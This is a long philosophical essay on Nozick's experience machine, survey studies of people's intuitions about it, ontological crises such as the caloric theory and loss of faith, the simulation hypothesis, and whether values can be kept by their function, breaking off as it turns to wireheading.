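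Roger Crisp also defends hedonism, and his *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) urges philosophers to take the theory more seriously. In his book *Reasons and the Good*, published the same year, he replies to the experience machine, as Silverstein does, by asking where our intuitions come from. But Eden Lin's *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2015) notes that, of the two, only Silverstein claims such an argument can deprive the intuitions of all their force as evidence.

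Silverstein in effect preserves a value by its function. He asks what caring about reality did for us, answers that it made us happy, and concludes that the machine would serve us better. The substitutability objection therefore applies to his reply too. Even if a value arose because it served happiness, it doesn't follow that happiness is what the person now values.

Silverstein's own account shows that what causes a desire can differ from what the desire is for. The student who keeps studying when it no longer makes her happy now wants to study philosophy. A pill that gave her the same pleasure would provide what first attracted her, not what she has come to want. Silverstein can say that her desire "points" to happiness only in the sense that happiness caused it. Similarly, Ruth may have grown fond of Tom's letters because they cheered her up, and now mainly want to know how he is.

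Silverstein's claim that the history of our desires supports hedonism is weaker still. Lin compares it with an argument from evolution. Suppose we hold our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. It wouldn't follow that the judgement that reproduction is good is more reliable than our other value judgements, and the same goes for happiness. The theory of conditioning can also explain by itself why our desires tend to lead to happiness, since the ones that made us miserable would have faded, and this leaves no coincidence for hedonism to explain. Silverstein also allows in a note that happiness may be only a large part of the explanation of how desires form. If so, he can't say that all desires point towards happiness.

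Buscicchi objects that Silverstein needs psychological hedonism, the theory that people are only ever motivated by pleasure, and that people who refuse the machine are counterexamples to it. This is not quite fair, because Silverstein agrees that people want other things for their own sake. His claim is about how they came to want them. Buscicchi's concession that pleasure may explain part of the refusal is more convincing. Just as someone may avoid the dentist because she dreads the chair, she may refuse the machine because she dreads the tank, even if Nozick tells her the distress will last only a few moments.

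The point about unfamiliar conditions is the best part of Silverstein's reply. If we learned to value reality in a world where deception hurts, we have reason to be less confident about a world where it doesn't. But this only makes us uncertain whether to plug in, and gives us no reason to think we should. The point is also mainly about whether refusing is wise. Ruth's attachment to real friends is one of her values however she acquired it, so a method for preserving her values has to take account of it.

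### Two lives that feel the same

Lin prefers to leave the offer out. Compare two people, A and B, whose lives feel exactly the same from beginning to end, although B spends his in an experience machine. His argument is short:

1. A's life is better for A than B's is for B.
2. If hedonism is true, A's life is not better.
3. So hedonism is false.

Crisp had described a similar pair of lives in 2006. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and shows courage, wit and love. The other is spent in the machine but seems just the same to the person living it.

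Nobody in Lin's comparison has to make a choice, so fear of the machine or a preference for the status quo is less likely to influence the answer. The comparison also avoids the step Silverstein attacked, because Lin appeals directly to an intuition about well-being instead of drawing conclusions about well-being from what people want. Since the experiences are the same, any difference in value has to come from something else. A hedonist may complain that the argument begs the question, because its premises can't all be true unless hedonism is false. Lin answers that the premises of any valid argument can't all be true unless its conclusion is true. He claims only that the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism, not that it settles the matter.

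People seem to share the intuition. In Rowland's (2017) *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, more than 90 per cent of respondents chose the real life when the two lives were equally happy. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that morality affects the judgement, since a real scientist, unlike an imaginary one, does something for the world.

Weijers and Nicholls also raise an objection they call the *freebie problem*. In Lin's comparison, choosing the real life doesn't mean giving up any happiness. Unless you are completely certain that only experience matters, you should choose the real life to be safe, just as you might accept a free ticket to a play you doubt you will enjoy. They would instead compare a very happy life in the machine with a slightly happy real one, so that choosing reality means giving up happiness, and ask people to rate each from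 1 to 10. The objection is strong against anyone who asks which life to choose, but weaker against Lin, who asks which life is better, because a cautious hedonist could choose A's life and still believe that the two are equally good.

The two thought experiments test different forms of the substitutability objection to function-based preservation. Lin's two lives score the same on $\phi$ if the role is an experience, so anyone who ranks A above B rejects the rule that equal scores have equal value. That supports the weak form of the objection, though a tie-breaking rule that keeps the original would give the answer most people want. Such a rule doesn't apply to Nozick's machine, because the machine offers more happiness than ordinary life. Someone who refuses it is turning down a substitute that scores higher, and the strong form depends on people making that choice.

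### The deceived businessman

An older example also compares two lives that feel the same, but it involves no machine. Shelly Kagan described it in the 1990s, and Weijers and Nicholls retell it. Two successful businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the business would soon be bankrupt.

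Nozick used much the same case in 1989. He asked whether we would wish our children a life of great satisfaction that depended on deceptions they would never detect, and he thought few of us would call such a life wonderful. Asking about our own children helps keep the question on well-being, because parents who wish their children a good life are usually thinking of what would be good for the children.

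The businessman lives outside the machine. He makes real decisions, meets real people, and can be brave or generous, so at least two of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine do not apply to him. But he lacks the love and respect he believes he has. His case is therefore closer to Ruth's worry about friendship than the machine is. It also shows that a substitute for a friend can be a living person who acts the part well.

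Weijers and Nicholls say that the businessman example makes Lin's comparison nearly redundant. But the people around the businessman are exploiting him, so we may be reacting to their cruelty or injustice rather than to how well his life went. Nobody exploits B in Lin's comparison, though his machine may repel us for other reasons. If a reader thinks both men are worse off than their counterparts, neither cruelty nor dislike of machines can explain both judgements. The freebie problem remains, because in both cases the better life requires no sacrifice.

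A hedonist can still ask how something that never affects a person's experience could make that person worse off. Silverstein quotes the philosopher D. W. Haslett, who complains that people who tell such stories never give a reason. A theory of well-being should give one, and the businessman's case does not. But function-based preservation has to be judged by what the businessman valued. He wanted his wife to love him, and a wife who only seemed to love him would not have been what he wanted, even if he was happy with her all his life.

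## Do people refuse the machine because they value reality?

Nozick assumed that most people would refuse the machine, and he supplied their reasons himself. Philosophers have since tested both assumptions with surveys. Most people do refuse when they read Nozick's own description, but far fewer refuse when researchers reword it. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson 2018) describes how hedonists have used these results to deny that the intuition against their theory is widespread.

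The surveys also matter for the substitutability objection. If Ruth turns down simulated letters only out of caution or habit, she may be making a mistake, and preserving values by their function may be right.

### Learning that you are already in the machine

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer. He asked students to imagine that a reliable source had told them they were already living in an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. In one version, the student was really a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and in another, a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. A third version gave no details of the real life. About 24 students read each version, according to Dan Weijers's talk *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

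De Brigard asked students whether they would leave an experience machine for reality. Only 3 of 24 chose reality when it was a life in prison. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose it when they were told nothing about it, and 50 per cent chose it when it was a life in Monaco. When De Brigard added to the version without details that life outside was nothing like the life they had experienced so far, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

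The prison result proves little, because someone can care about reality and still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. Buscicchi nevertheless gives it as the result of reversing the offer. The version without details is a fairer test. About half left and about half stayed, whereas nearly all should have left if people cared only about reality, and nearly all should have stayed if they cared only about keeping the life they knew. The groups were also very small. With 24 people, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true share from about 35 to 72 per cent, and this version and Monaco differ by a single student.

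The Monaco result is the most puzzling. An artist's life there is real and sounds more pleasant than most students' lives, so people who valued reality, pleasure or both should have chosen it. De Brigard's explanation is that people want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is virtual.

De Brigard (2025) defends a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and names risk aversion as another possible influence. He also points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual environments such as Second Life. This is good evidence that a simulated place can matter to people, but weaker evidence that they would accept simulated company, because the other characters in Second Life generally have real people behind them.

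### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Psychologists use the term *status quo bias* for an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013) describes some of the evidence in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. In one set of experiments, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, for filling out a survey. They could then swap at no cost, but only about 10 per cent did. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some had an expensive, reliable service and others a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination that the researchers had labelled as their current one, and only 6 per cent wanted what the other group had. Part of the explanation may be that losing something matters to people about twice as much as gaining something equivalent.

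Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to detect status quo bias, using the example of technology that would enhance human intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence, we should ask whether they think it would be good to lower it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. The test puts the burden of proof on people who reject both changes, but it does not show that they are wrong.

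Weijers applies the test to the machine with a story he calls the Trip to Reality. At a conference, you learn you are living in an experience machine, and you take a pill that lets you see the real world. It is much like the one you know, but a little duller. Nearly all your friends and family turn out to be in machines or not to exist. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realize he isn't the man you know as Dad. Another pill would take you back to the machine and erase your memory of the trip. Weijers says that when he presents both cases, far more people choose the machine in the Trip to Reality than in Nozick's case.

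He takes this as a sign of status quo bias. But the story changes more than which life is familiar. Going back to reality also means losing nearly everyone you love, so someone who refuses may be trying to keep those people rather than to avoid change.

### Removing the distractions

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to separate the possible influences on people's choices. In August 2012, he surveyed two first-year philosophy classes and two first-year marketing classes. Each student read one of seven scenarios, chose an answer and explained it. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality.

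Many refused for reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude. According to Buscicchi, about a third of those who refused ignored some part of the description, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent objected to coming out every two years, which they thought would be depressing. Weijers also discounted answers that called the machine scary or unnatural, treating them as signs of an overactive imagination. Buscicchi rightly objects to this, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

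Weijers then changed the scenario in three steps. In the 2018 talk, which combines his earlier studies, he reports that the share choosing reality fell by 16 percentage points at the first step and by 12 at each of the other two.

- The first step keeps the choice personal but cuts down the irrelevant details. The drop shows how much of the refusal came from reactions to Nozick's description, such as distrust of the machine.
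- Participants next advise a stranger named Boris. This reduces the influence of their fears for themselves and their attachment to their own lives.
- In the last version, Boris discovers that he has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Neither option is the status quo for him, so a preference for the familiar shouldn't favour either one.

Boris had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Participants must assume that the machines always work perfectly, ignore the effects on his family and friends, and say what is "the best thing for Boris to do for himself". In the 2012 sample, 54.5 per cent chose the machine for him. That is too close to half to show a majority, and Weijers concludes only that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

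The last step has the weakest evidence. In a 2011 version of the experiment, 45 of 93 participants (48 per cent) told Boris to connect when reality was his status quo, and 75 of 124 (60 per cent) did so when it was not. The difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, even on a test that looks only for a difference in the expected direction.

Boris's case is also weaker evidence about substitution than about hedonism. He has lived half his life in each place, which makes the status quo neutral but leaves no single original life to replace. This removes part of what the objection is about. The question is also only about what is good for Boris, not what he values.

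### Losing the people you know

Smith (2011), in *Can we test the experience machine?*, criticizes De Brigard's small groups, his reliance on students and the lack of detail about his procedure. His main objection is that students who left De Brigard's machine would lose their relationships and their place in society. Nozick's machine is different, since he says other people can plug in too. Smith surveyed a more varied group from two countries. When returning to reality meant starting life anew, 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine. He thinks they could have been rationally choosing to keep particular things they valued, such as people and places.

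Smith also doubts that any survey can settle the matter, because respondents cannot put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. Buscicchi replies that their detachment may make them more rational. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is a calm judgement about well-being, but it is less convincing as a defence of surveys that try to find out what people care about, since someone may not realize how much her friends matter to her until she is about to lose them.

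Weijers tested the point about relationships with American adults recruited online. His first version offered participants a permanent place in a machine that serves one person, where they would have a vastly more enjoyable life, free of illness and disability, with improved versions of their favourite people. Of 140 participants, 58 per cent said they should refuse. The second version added that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. Participants would never have contact with them again, but by plugging in they could experience contact with improved versions of them. Only 32 per cent of 101 participants said they should refuse.

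The 26-point difference is hard to explain as a simple reluctance to act, because refusing meant doing nothing in both versions. The machine was also equally pleasant in both. The versions differed in whether people who stayed out would keep their real friends. Many participants apparently would not exchange their friends for improved copies but would accept the copies once the friends were gone. They preferred imitations of people they knew to real strangers, at least when the imitations came with a much more enjoyable life.

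Weijers also looked for personal traits that predicted the answers. In the first version, people were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed in the past week or scored high on a measure of closed-mindedness. In the second, the only clear predictor was having supportive relationships, and people who had them were more likely to plug in. The association ran in the same direction in the first version, where their real friends were still available, so having the most to regain may not explain it. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

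### When the machine offers more pleasure

Rowland replies that someone can choose the machine for Boris and still value reality. Perhaps reality and pleasure are both good for us, but pleasure matters more, and a large gain in pleasure can make up for losing touch with the world. Rowland points to De Brigard's results, where 87 per cent preferred the machine to a real life in prison but only half preferred it to a real life in Monaco. The difference makes sense if people were weighing how pleasant each real life would be.

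The same is true of Ruth. At the prices she faced, she would do better to buy simulated letters even if she thought a real one was worth ten of them. Her choice would not show that she sees no difference between them, but it would count against the strong form of the objection, because she would be choosing the substitutes by her own values.

Rowland's survey avoided this problem by making Boris equally happy in both lives. Only 8 of the 81 participants chose the machine for him, and seven of those either thought it would be safer or more pleasant or seemed to have ticked the wrong box. Buscicchi says Rowland made a serious mistake by not letting participants answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland did ask participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality indicated that the choice made no difference. This answers much of the criticism, although some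 indifferent participants may have invented a reason after having to choose. The freebie problem that Weijers and Nicholls raise also remains.

### Pills and pure pleasure

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that makes people feel better. According to Buscicchi, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. Pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes, which may explain part of the difference. But someone who takes the pill also continues to live in the real world and see real friends. As Buscicchi points out, the choice is then between pleasure and having feelings that suit one's situation, so we can't assume the two results measure the same preference.

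Inglis (2021) removed the simulated world from the thought experiment. She asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides constant, pure pleasure. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about. This machine resembles the electrode that lifts Ruth's mood. Buscicchi suggests other explanations. For example, people may have imagined the machine as boring, or made a moral judgement about everyone's future instead of thinking about their own well-being.

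### Do philosophers give better answers?

Some philosophers defend the traditional argument by saying that experts are better than students at following the rules of a thought experiment. Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by presenting several versions of the experience machine scenario to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. Buscicchi reports that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers gave reasons that ignored or exaggerated parts of the scenario.

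Weijers's explanation is that we can't observe how our intuitions form, so knowing about a bias doesn't let us correct for it. Even social psychologists who know that people tend to overrate themselves consider themselves more moral than average. Philosophers may also have learned from textbooks that one ought to refuse the machine.

These results are a serious problem for the expertise defence. But some answers that researchers counted as mistakes are useful evidence about substitution. One philosopher could not ignore their husband and son, and another answered that a girlfriend would be sad. Although these answers break the rules of a question about one's own well-being, they help show what someone values in a relationship.

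### The case for calling it a mistake

If De Brigard is right that people refuse the machine mainly because they want to keep what they have, their refusal is weaker evidence that they value reality as such. But someone who prefers what she has to an equally good replacement is still refusing a substitute, and the formula for filling a role gives no extra weight to the original for being hers.

The experiment with mugs and chocolate bars suggests that the formula is right to leave this out. Researchers gave each student one or the other at random, yet students in both groups kept what they had. It is hard to believe that a random draw a few minutes earlier made the mug the better gift for one student and the chocolate bar the better gift for another. If Ruth's preference for Tom's letters is like this, a method that ignores it may serve her better than one that preserves it.

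Weijers thinks it is irrational to prefer real family relationships to simulated ones that feel as good or better, since inside the machine we would not know the difference. He compares them to a child's old baby shoes, which can be worth a great deal to a parent because of the happy memories they bring back. He thinks it would still be irrational to prefer the shoes to something that would bring more joy, other things being equal.

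This argument assumes that only experiences count. A parent who wants her real son, and not only the experience of having him, is not misjudging how much joy a simulation would bring. Weijers also agrees with a reviewer that, in the Trip to Reality, it may be rational to stay in the machine for the sake of our close relationships there, and he welcomes this because it helps hedonism. A hedonist can consistently accept both judgements only by assuming that a relationship matters solely for how it feels. Someone who doubts that has no reason to respect attachment to simulated relatives while dismissing attachment to real ones.

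### The case for calling it a value

Two couples with equally healthy and charming babies would refuse to swap them. If the hospital had sent each baby home with the other couple, they would also refuse to swap back a few years later. Their preferences depend on where they started, just as the students' preferences for mugs did. But the couples can give the explanation that Bostrom and Ord ask for. Each couple has cared for a particular child and loves that child, not whichever one best fills the role.

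One way to tell the two cases apart is to explain to people where their preference came from. A student who learns about status quo bias may then take the chocolate, but parents who learn that they would have loved another baby just as much will still want to keep their own. Researchers could explain the bias to people who refuse the machine and then ask them again. A second refusal would be better evidence of what they value than a single answer on a form.

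Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, says that whether the preference is a bias may depend on whether people need their relationships to continue in reality or only in their experience. In his two surveys, many more people refused when staying out meant keeping their friends, which suggests that many want the real relationships when they can have them. That supports treating at least part of the refusal as a value. There is a much weaker case for treating a preference as a value when it comes from fear of a breakdown or from not wanting to bother with a change.

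Treating the preference as a value supports a slightly different form of the substitutability objection. Someone attached to one particular friend may reject a new human friend as firmly as a simulated one, because neither is the person she knows. Ruth's complaint was narrower, since she could accept letters from a new friend. Evidence of attachment supports her complaint only if it also shows that people treat real and simulated replacements differently. In Weijers's second survey, most participants chose improved simulations of their lost friends over a real world without those friends.

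## Does the verdict carry over when the original object never existed?

In a second survey, Weijers asked people to imagine losing friends who had really existed, whereas someone in an ontological crisis may learn that the friends never existed.

Nozick's chooser can keep her real friends by staying out of the experience machine, so when she refuses to enter, she ranks them above it. If they had never existed, she could not choose them, but she could accept a substitute, give up the value, or settle for a *partial successor*, something real that has part of what she valued in the original.

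Suppose Ruth discovers that Tom does not exist. A company that supplies pen friends made him up, and an employee named Mara wrote his letters from a file of his opinions and jokes. The company now offers Ruth simulated letters that would feel just like the old ones. Mara offers to write as herself, though she is less funny than Tom. Ruth could also stop corresponding.

Her earlier refusal of simulated letters doesn't tell her what to do now. Someone who would rather own a painting than a copy may be glad to hang the copy after the painting burns, while someone else would prefer a bare wall. Both could refuse Nozick's machine, because refusing it shows only that they think a substitute is worse than the original, not whether they think it is worse than nothing.

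The objection to function-based preservation was that the method ranks a substitute at least as high as the original. But $U^*$ ranks only states that the new ontology can describe, and the original may not appear in any of them. The objection must therefore become that the method ranks simulated letters above Mara's, or above no letters at all, when Ruth's values would rank them below. If Ruth turned down simulated letters before because nobody had written them, she has the same reason to prefer Mara's, even if Mara's cheer her up less. We would need to know more about her to tell whether she would prefer simulated letters to none.

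### Caloric fluid

Suppose someone who has always liked warmth learns the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and concludes that caloric is what makes warm things good. Then physicists show that no such fluid exists and that heat is the motion of particles. Arbital describes three things she could do. She could give up caring about warmth. She could look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity, and value that. Or she could drop the theory, go back to the liking for warm things she had before she heard of caloric, and ask what that liking applies to in the world the physicists describe.

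Looking for the real thing most like the nonexistent original invites substitution most openly. Electricity is invisible and flows through solid objects, as caloric was supposed to, but an electrically charged room would not satisfy someone who wanted a warm one. The search goes wrong because it is based on resemblance to a theory that the person adopted only to explain something else, in this case warmth.

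A defender of function-based preservation can do better by asking what caloric was supposed to do. According to the theory, it melted ice and passed from hot things to cold ones. Moving particles do both, and since caloric didn't exist, they had been doing both all along. If the effects that people credited to an imaginary object were real, something else was already filling its role, and a search for a filler may lead back to that thing.

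This is a good result for the lover of warmth, because the warmth she liked in the first place was filling the role. The method and the return to the earlier feeling both give her back her warm bath.

### When a believer loses God

The Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, gives loss of faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. The believer's goals came from a particular view of life, and she has to rebuild them once she no longer holds that view.

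In Yudkowsky's Arbital example, a believer holds that an act is good if God wants it, and then comes to think there is no God. She could spend her life in horror at the gap this leaves, look for the closest thing to a God and obey that, or give up the theory and return to the feelings about right and wrong that led her to it. As with heat, Yudkowsky thinks each response is consistent, but he expects a person who is still confused to find the third most appealing, because her theory depended on a factual mistake and she would have to stretch it a long way to keep it. He contrasts her with Alice, who believes in private property and is troubled to learn that property is made of atoms. Alice never based her view on a mistake about atoms, so she can keep the whole theory and say that people own some atoms.

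Obeying the closest thing to a God is risky for the same reason as valuing electricity. A powerful leader can issue commands as a God would, but may be neither wise nor good. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens with an inborn sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. When they begin to doubt it, they have no earlier feeling to go back to. They might accept commands from a Queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build a superintelligent one. Building one would fill a role that nothing had ever filled, though he suspects they would more likely ask the Queen what to do.

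Function-based preservation gives a stranger result for prayer than for caloric. Suppose the believer prayed every night and came away feeling forgiven. If there is no God, something else produced the feeling, perhaps the quiet, the familiar words and her own imagination, and she still has all of these. If the role of prayer was to make her feel forgiven, then on this view she can go on praying to nobody, or take a pill that has the same effect, and she has lost nothing she valued. She may reply that she wanted God to forgive her, and that the feeling alone is not enough.

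It is harder to say what her original values imply about the pill. Many believers think worshiping a false god is worse than not worshiping at all, so even before the crisis they seem to have preferred going without to accepting a substitute. But if they thought so because worship belongs to the true God, they lose that reason when they stop believing in him. A wish not to be fooled would be a better basis for refusing the pill, because it doesn't depend on whether God exists.

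She can also lose something by returning to earlier feelings. Yudkowsky points out that some of the principles people most treasure, such as rights for all thinking beings, are not inborn, and that people may have reached them partly through mistakes. Christian theology, for example, seems to have helped cause opposition to slavery. A believer who discarded everything she had learned from her religion might be left with the morality of a small child. Yudkowsky leaves open how much to keep. He considers keeping explicit moral theories unless doing so would stretch them enormously, distrusting any that came from fragile reasoning, or, most drastically, starting again from the intuitions alone.

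### Keeping a feeling about the world

Going back to a feeling sounds like a step towards the experience machine, which supplies only feelings. If the believer decides that feeling forgiven was what mattered, the pill gives her what she needs. Sotala would have less difficulty with this, since he suspects that people were aiming at feelings all along.

But someone can use a feeling to find out what she values without making the feeling her goal. A glass of brandy may make her feel warm in a cold house. If she wanted the house to be warm, she still has a reason to light the fire. She usually recognized a warm house by feeling warm, and brandy makes that feeling a less reliable guide.

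Yudkowsky advises people who feel nothing when they picture fast-moving particles to picture warmth as well, because the particles' motion is what warmth is. They adjust their feelings to fit the facts about the bath water, whereas the designer of an experience machine starts with the feeling and arranges whatever will produce it, whether or not there is any water.

This way of going back works only if the feeling was about something outside the person, or could sensibly be about such a thing now. The believer has several feelings of that kind. Her wish for hungry people to be fed was always about hungry people. Her gratitude for her life could go to those who brought her up, and anyone she has wronged can forgive her. These people are partial successors, since none of them does everything she thought God did. But nobody knows everything about her and loves her anyway, and if that was what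 she valued most, she has lost it. She might go on praying for comfort, as long as she doesn't take the comfort as a sign that somebody is listening.

Yudkowsky's test of imagining that you had grown up knowing the facts is less reliable here than it was for heat. It works well against needless despair about particles, but it can remove a real objection to a substitute as easily as it removes a confusion. Someone who grew up knowing that the people around her were mindless imitations might never have learned to want anything else, so her contentment wouldn't show that we should be content with them too.

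### Finding out that your life was simulated

The reversed scenario that De Brigard gave his students also describes an ontological crisis. Someone who learns that she has always lived in a machine has to decide whether her friends and work still matter. She is more like the believer than like Nozick's chooser, because she has no real version of her friends to go back to.

It isn't clear which option is the substitute, since the friends in the machine are the only ones she has ever had. If she valued those particular friends, whatever they turned out to be, staying keeps the originals, and the strangers outside would be the replacements. If she valued them as people who knew and liked her, she may never have had what she valued. Before the discovery, she had no need to distinguish these two ways of valuing them.

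Philosophy Now's *A Survival Guide for Living in the Simulation* also draws the contrast with Nozick, and says that a simulation is reality for someone who has spent her entire life in it. This is plausible for her house and her street. Whether it is true of her friends depends on whether they have minds, and De Brigard's scenario doesn't specify whether anyone else in the machine does. Of the roughly half of his students who chose to leave, some may have thought they were abandoning real companions, while others may have thought their companions had no minds.

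### Tables made of bits

The philosopher David Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that most of this person's beliefs about the world around her would still be true. He considers someone whose mind has always received its experiences from, and sent its decisions to, a computer simulation of a whole world. He claims that this amounts to three things being true at once:

- Physical processes consist, at a deeper level, of computation.
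- Beings outside space and time as she knows them created her world.
- Her mind is outside that world too, and interacts with it.

Some scientists have proposed the first, many religious people believe something like the second, and Descartes believed something like the third. None of them implies that there are no tables, and Chalmers sees no reason why all three together would. The person in the simulation should conclude that her table exists and is made of bits, the zeros and ones that a computer processes. Similarly, we can learn from quantum mechanics that tables are stranger than we thought without concluding that there aren't any.

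Chalmers agrees with the obvious reply that simulating a thing doesn't, in general, produce the thing. But he argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world could turn out to be what underlies the real one. If we discovered such a computation beneath our own atoms and learned that somebody had built it as a simulation, we would still believe in atoms. He adds that the computation has to be connected in the right way to someone's experiences, and that otherwise it is only a simulation.

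If he is right, the discovery is like learning that heat is moving particles. The table is made of bits, so composition-based rescue applies and the bits have whatever value the table had. A carpenter who learns that she has lived in a simulation can still be proud of her tables, because they are the same tables and hold up plates as well as before.

The argument doesn't help someone deciding whether to enter Nozick's machine. Chalmers says that if someone connected you to a simulation only yesterday, and you now seem to be in a Las Vegas casino, your belief that you are in Las Vegas is false. You learned the name "Las Vegas" outside the simulation, and you are still thinking about the city there. So a simulated table can be an original for someone who has always lived with it, but a substitute for someone who has just left the real one.

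In his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers also argues from roles, saying that photons are whatever plays the photon role. This resembles function-based preservation, but it doesn't let in the same substitutes. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a 2024 reply to critics of the book, Chalmers explains that he uses a role to identify which thing we have been talking about. He allows that in some other possible world something might play the role of space without being space. So a thing isn't space just because it would do the same job, and something that could do a table's job isn't for that reason the carpenter's table.

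Chalmers also accepts that some words turn out to refer to nothing. His example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Real events caused people to talk about phlogiston, so a word can have a real cause and still refer to nothing. Chalmers offers no formula for distinguishing a table made of bits from phlogiston, and relies instead on judgements about what we should say if we made the discovery. People can disagree about those judgements.

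### Space, pitch and very small worlds

The philosopher Terry Horgan disagrees. He thinks we are directly acquainted with spatial properties and that things in a simulation don't have them, so its inhabitants are mostly wrong about their world. Chalmers replies that science has already taught us that apples lack the simple, basic redness they seem to have in experience, yet they are still red in the ordinary sense. Modern physics has shown much the same about space, yet the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If our everyday beliefs survived these discoveries, they could also survive the discovery that we live in a simulation.

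Christopher Peacocke, another critic, gives an example that resembles the substitutability objection but concerns what exists rather than what is valuable. He imagines a two-dimensional world of sounds, in which a sound can affect only other sounds of similar pitch. Sounds can move across pitch as well as across space. Pitch therefore does much of what a third dimension of space would do, but Peacocke denies that it is one. Chalmers answers that if pitch also caused our experiences of location, and always had, we would say that pitch was partly what space is made of. If it only affected how sounds move and interact, he finds the case less clear. His reply is therefore firm only if the role of space includes how space appears to us.

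In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that a large, stable simulation could contain most of what we care about. He worries that ours, if we are in one, might be small. It might contain only one city, or have begun ten years ago with everyone's memories already in place. Chalmers thinks a whole universe would be simpler to create, since its makers could choose a few laws and let it run. Schwitzgebel replies that it would also take more resources, and that makers who wanted only a city might find it easier to fake the rest.

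In a world that began ten years ago, a woman of fifty who treasures her childhood memories never had a childhood. The argument that simulated things are real but made of bits can't help her, because there was no childhood to be made of bits. Chalmers made a similar point in 2003 about *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose town is a stage set full of actors. He thinks we would soon get used to learning that we had always lived in a complete simulation, but might go insane if we learned we were in Truman's position.

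### Friends without minds

Truman has a real table but lacks friends who mean what they say. Chalmers also treats friends differently from tables. He thinks that when someone who has always lived in a simulation says "hair", the word refers to simulated hair, so she is right when she says she has some. But he doubts that the meaning of "friend" can change so easily. She has friends only if the others in the simulation have minds, either because they are connected to it as she is or because computation is enough to produce a mind.

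Helton (2023), in *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, makes this central to her reply to *Reality+*. A thing that holds tea and can be drunk from may be a mug whatever it is made of, but something that behaves like a friend may be an automaton with no inner life. She also argues that, for many people, whether a friend has an inner life matters far more than mugs do. She describes Alya, a woman with love, good work and old friends, who is right about what the people around her think and feel, but few or none of whose beliefs about things like shrubs and atoms amount to knowledge. Helton thinks this lack of knowledge would make Alya's life only slightly less meaningful, if at all, just as a pinch of salt can rescue a plain broth but make no difference to a rich stew.

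Chalmers largely agrees. He thinks that for most people a world in which nobody else was conscious would be very bad, and claims only that a simulated life can be roughly as good as a corresponding unsimulated one that contains corresponding minds. He differs from Helton in thinking it matters more that other people have minds than that we know they do. If your friends are conscious and you believe it without good grounds, he thinks you are only a little worse off than someone who knows. He adds that a gardener or a mathematician may get much of the value of her life from things other than people.

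On this view, how much the person in the reversed scenario has lost depends on the simulation. If it is complete and contains other minds, she has lost very little. If the other people in it are mindless, a nurse has never relieved anyone's pain, though a carpenter still has the tables she made.

Suppose, finally, that Ruth has lived in a simulation all her life and learns that Tom is one of the mindless ones. He is the only Tom she has ever written to, and his letters will be as warm as before. If their role was to cheer her up and make her feel remembered, they still fill it equally well, and function-based preservation gives her no reason to change anything. She might still decide to stay, since nobody outside has heard of her. Most of Weijers's participants made a similar choice when their real friends were out of reach. But if she had wanted somebody to remember her, she could stay and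 still think that she had lost a friend, and she would give up some of Tom's letters for one from a stranger who had read hers. She should make that exchange under the formula for $U^*$ only if the stranger's letter cheered her up more.

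## How is wireheading related to substitution?

If values are preserved by their function, Ruth could keep the mindless Tom because his letters still cheer her up. But if the letters' whole role is to cheer her up, she could replace them with a pill, or ask a surgeon to wire her brain to a switch. This is *wireheading*, which means getting the reward signal or the satisfied feeling directly, without the state of the world that it should track.

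### From a friend to an electric current

Three substitutions take Ruth from the real Tom to the switch. The first replaces him with simulated letters, so nobody will read her reply. The second replaces the letters with pleasure alone, so she gets no news or jokes and couldn't say why she was cheerful. The third keeps only the signal that makes her reach for the switch again, whether or not she enjoys it.

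Theories of well-being differ over how much substitution they allow. Nozick objects to losing Tom. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can accept that loss and still prefer the experience of friendship to a blank contentment, while a hedonist could accept enough of the contentment instead. None of these views gives Ruth a reason to accept a signal that she doesn't enjoy.

### Rats with a lever

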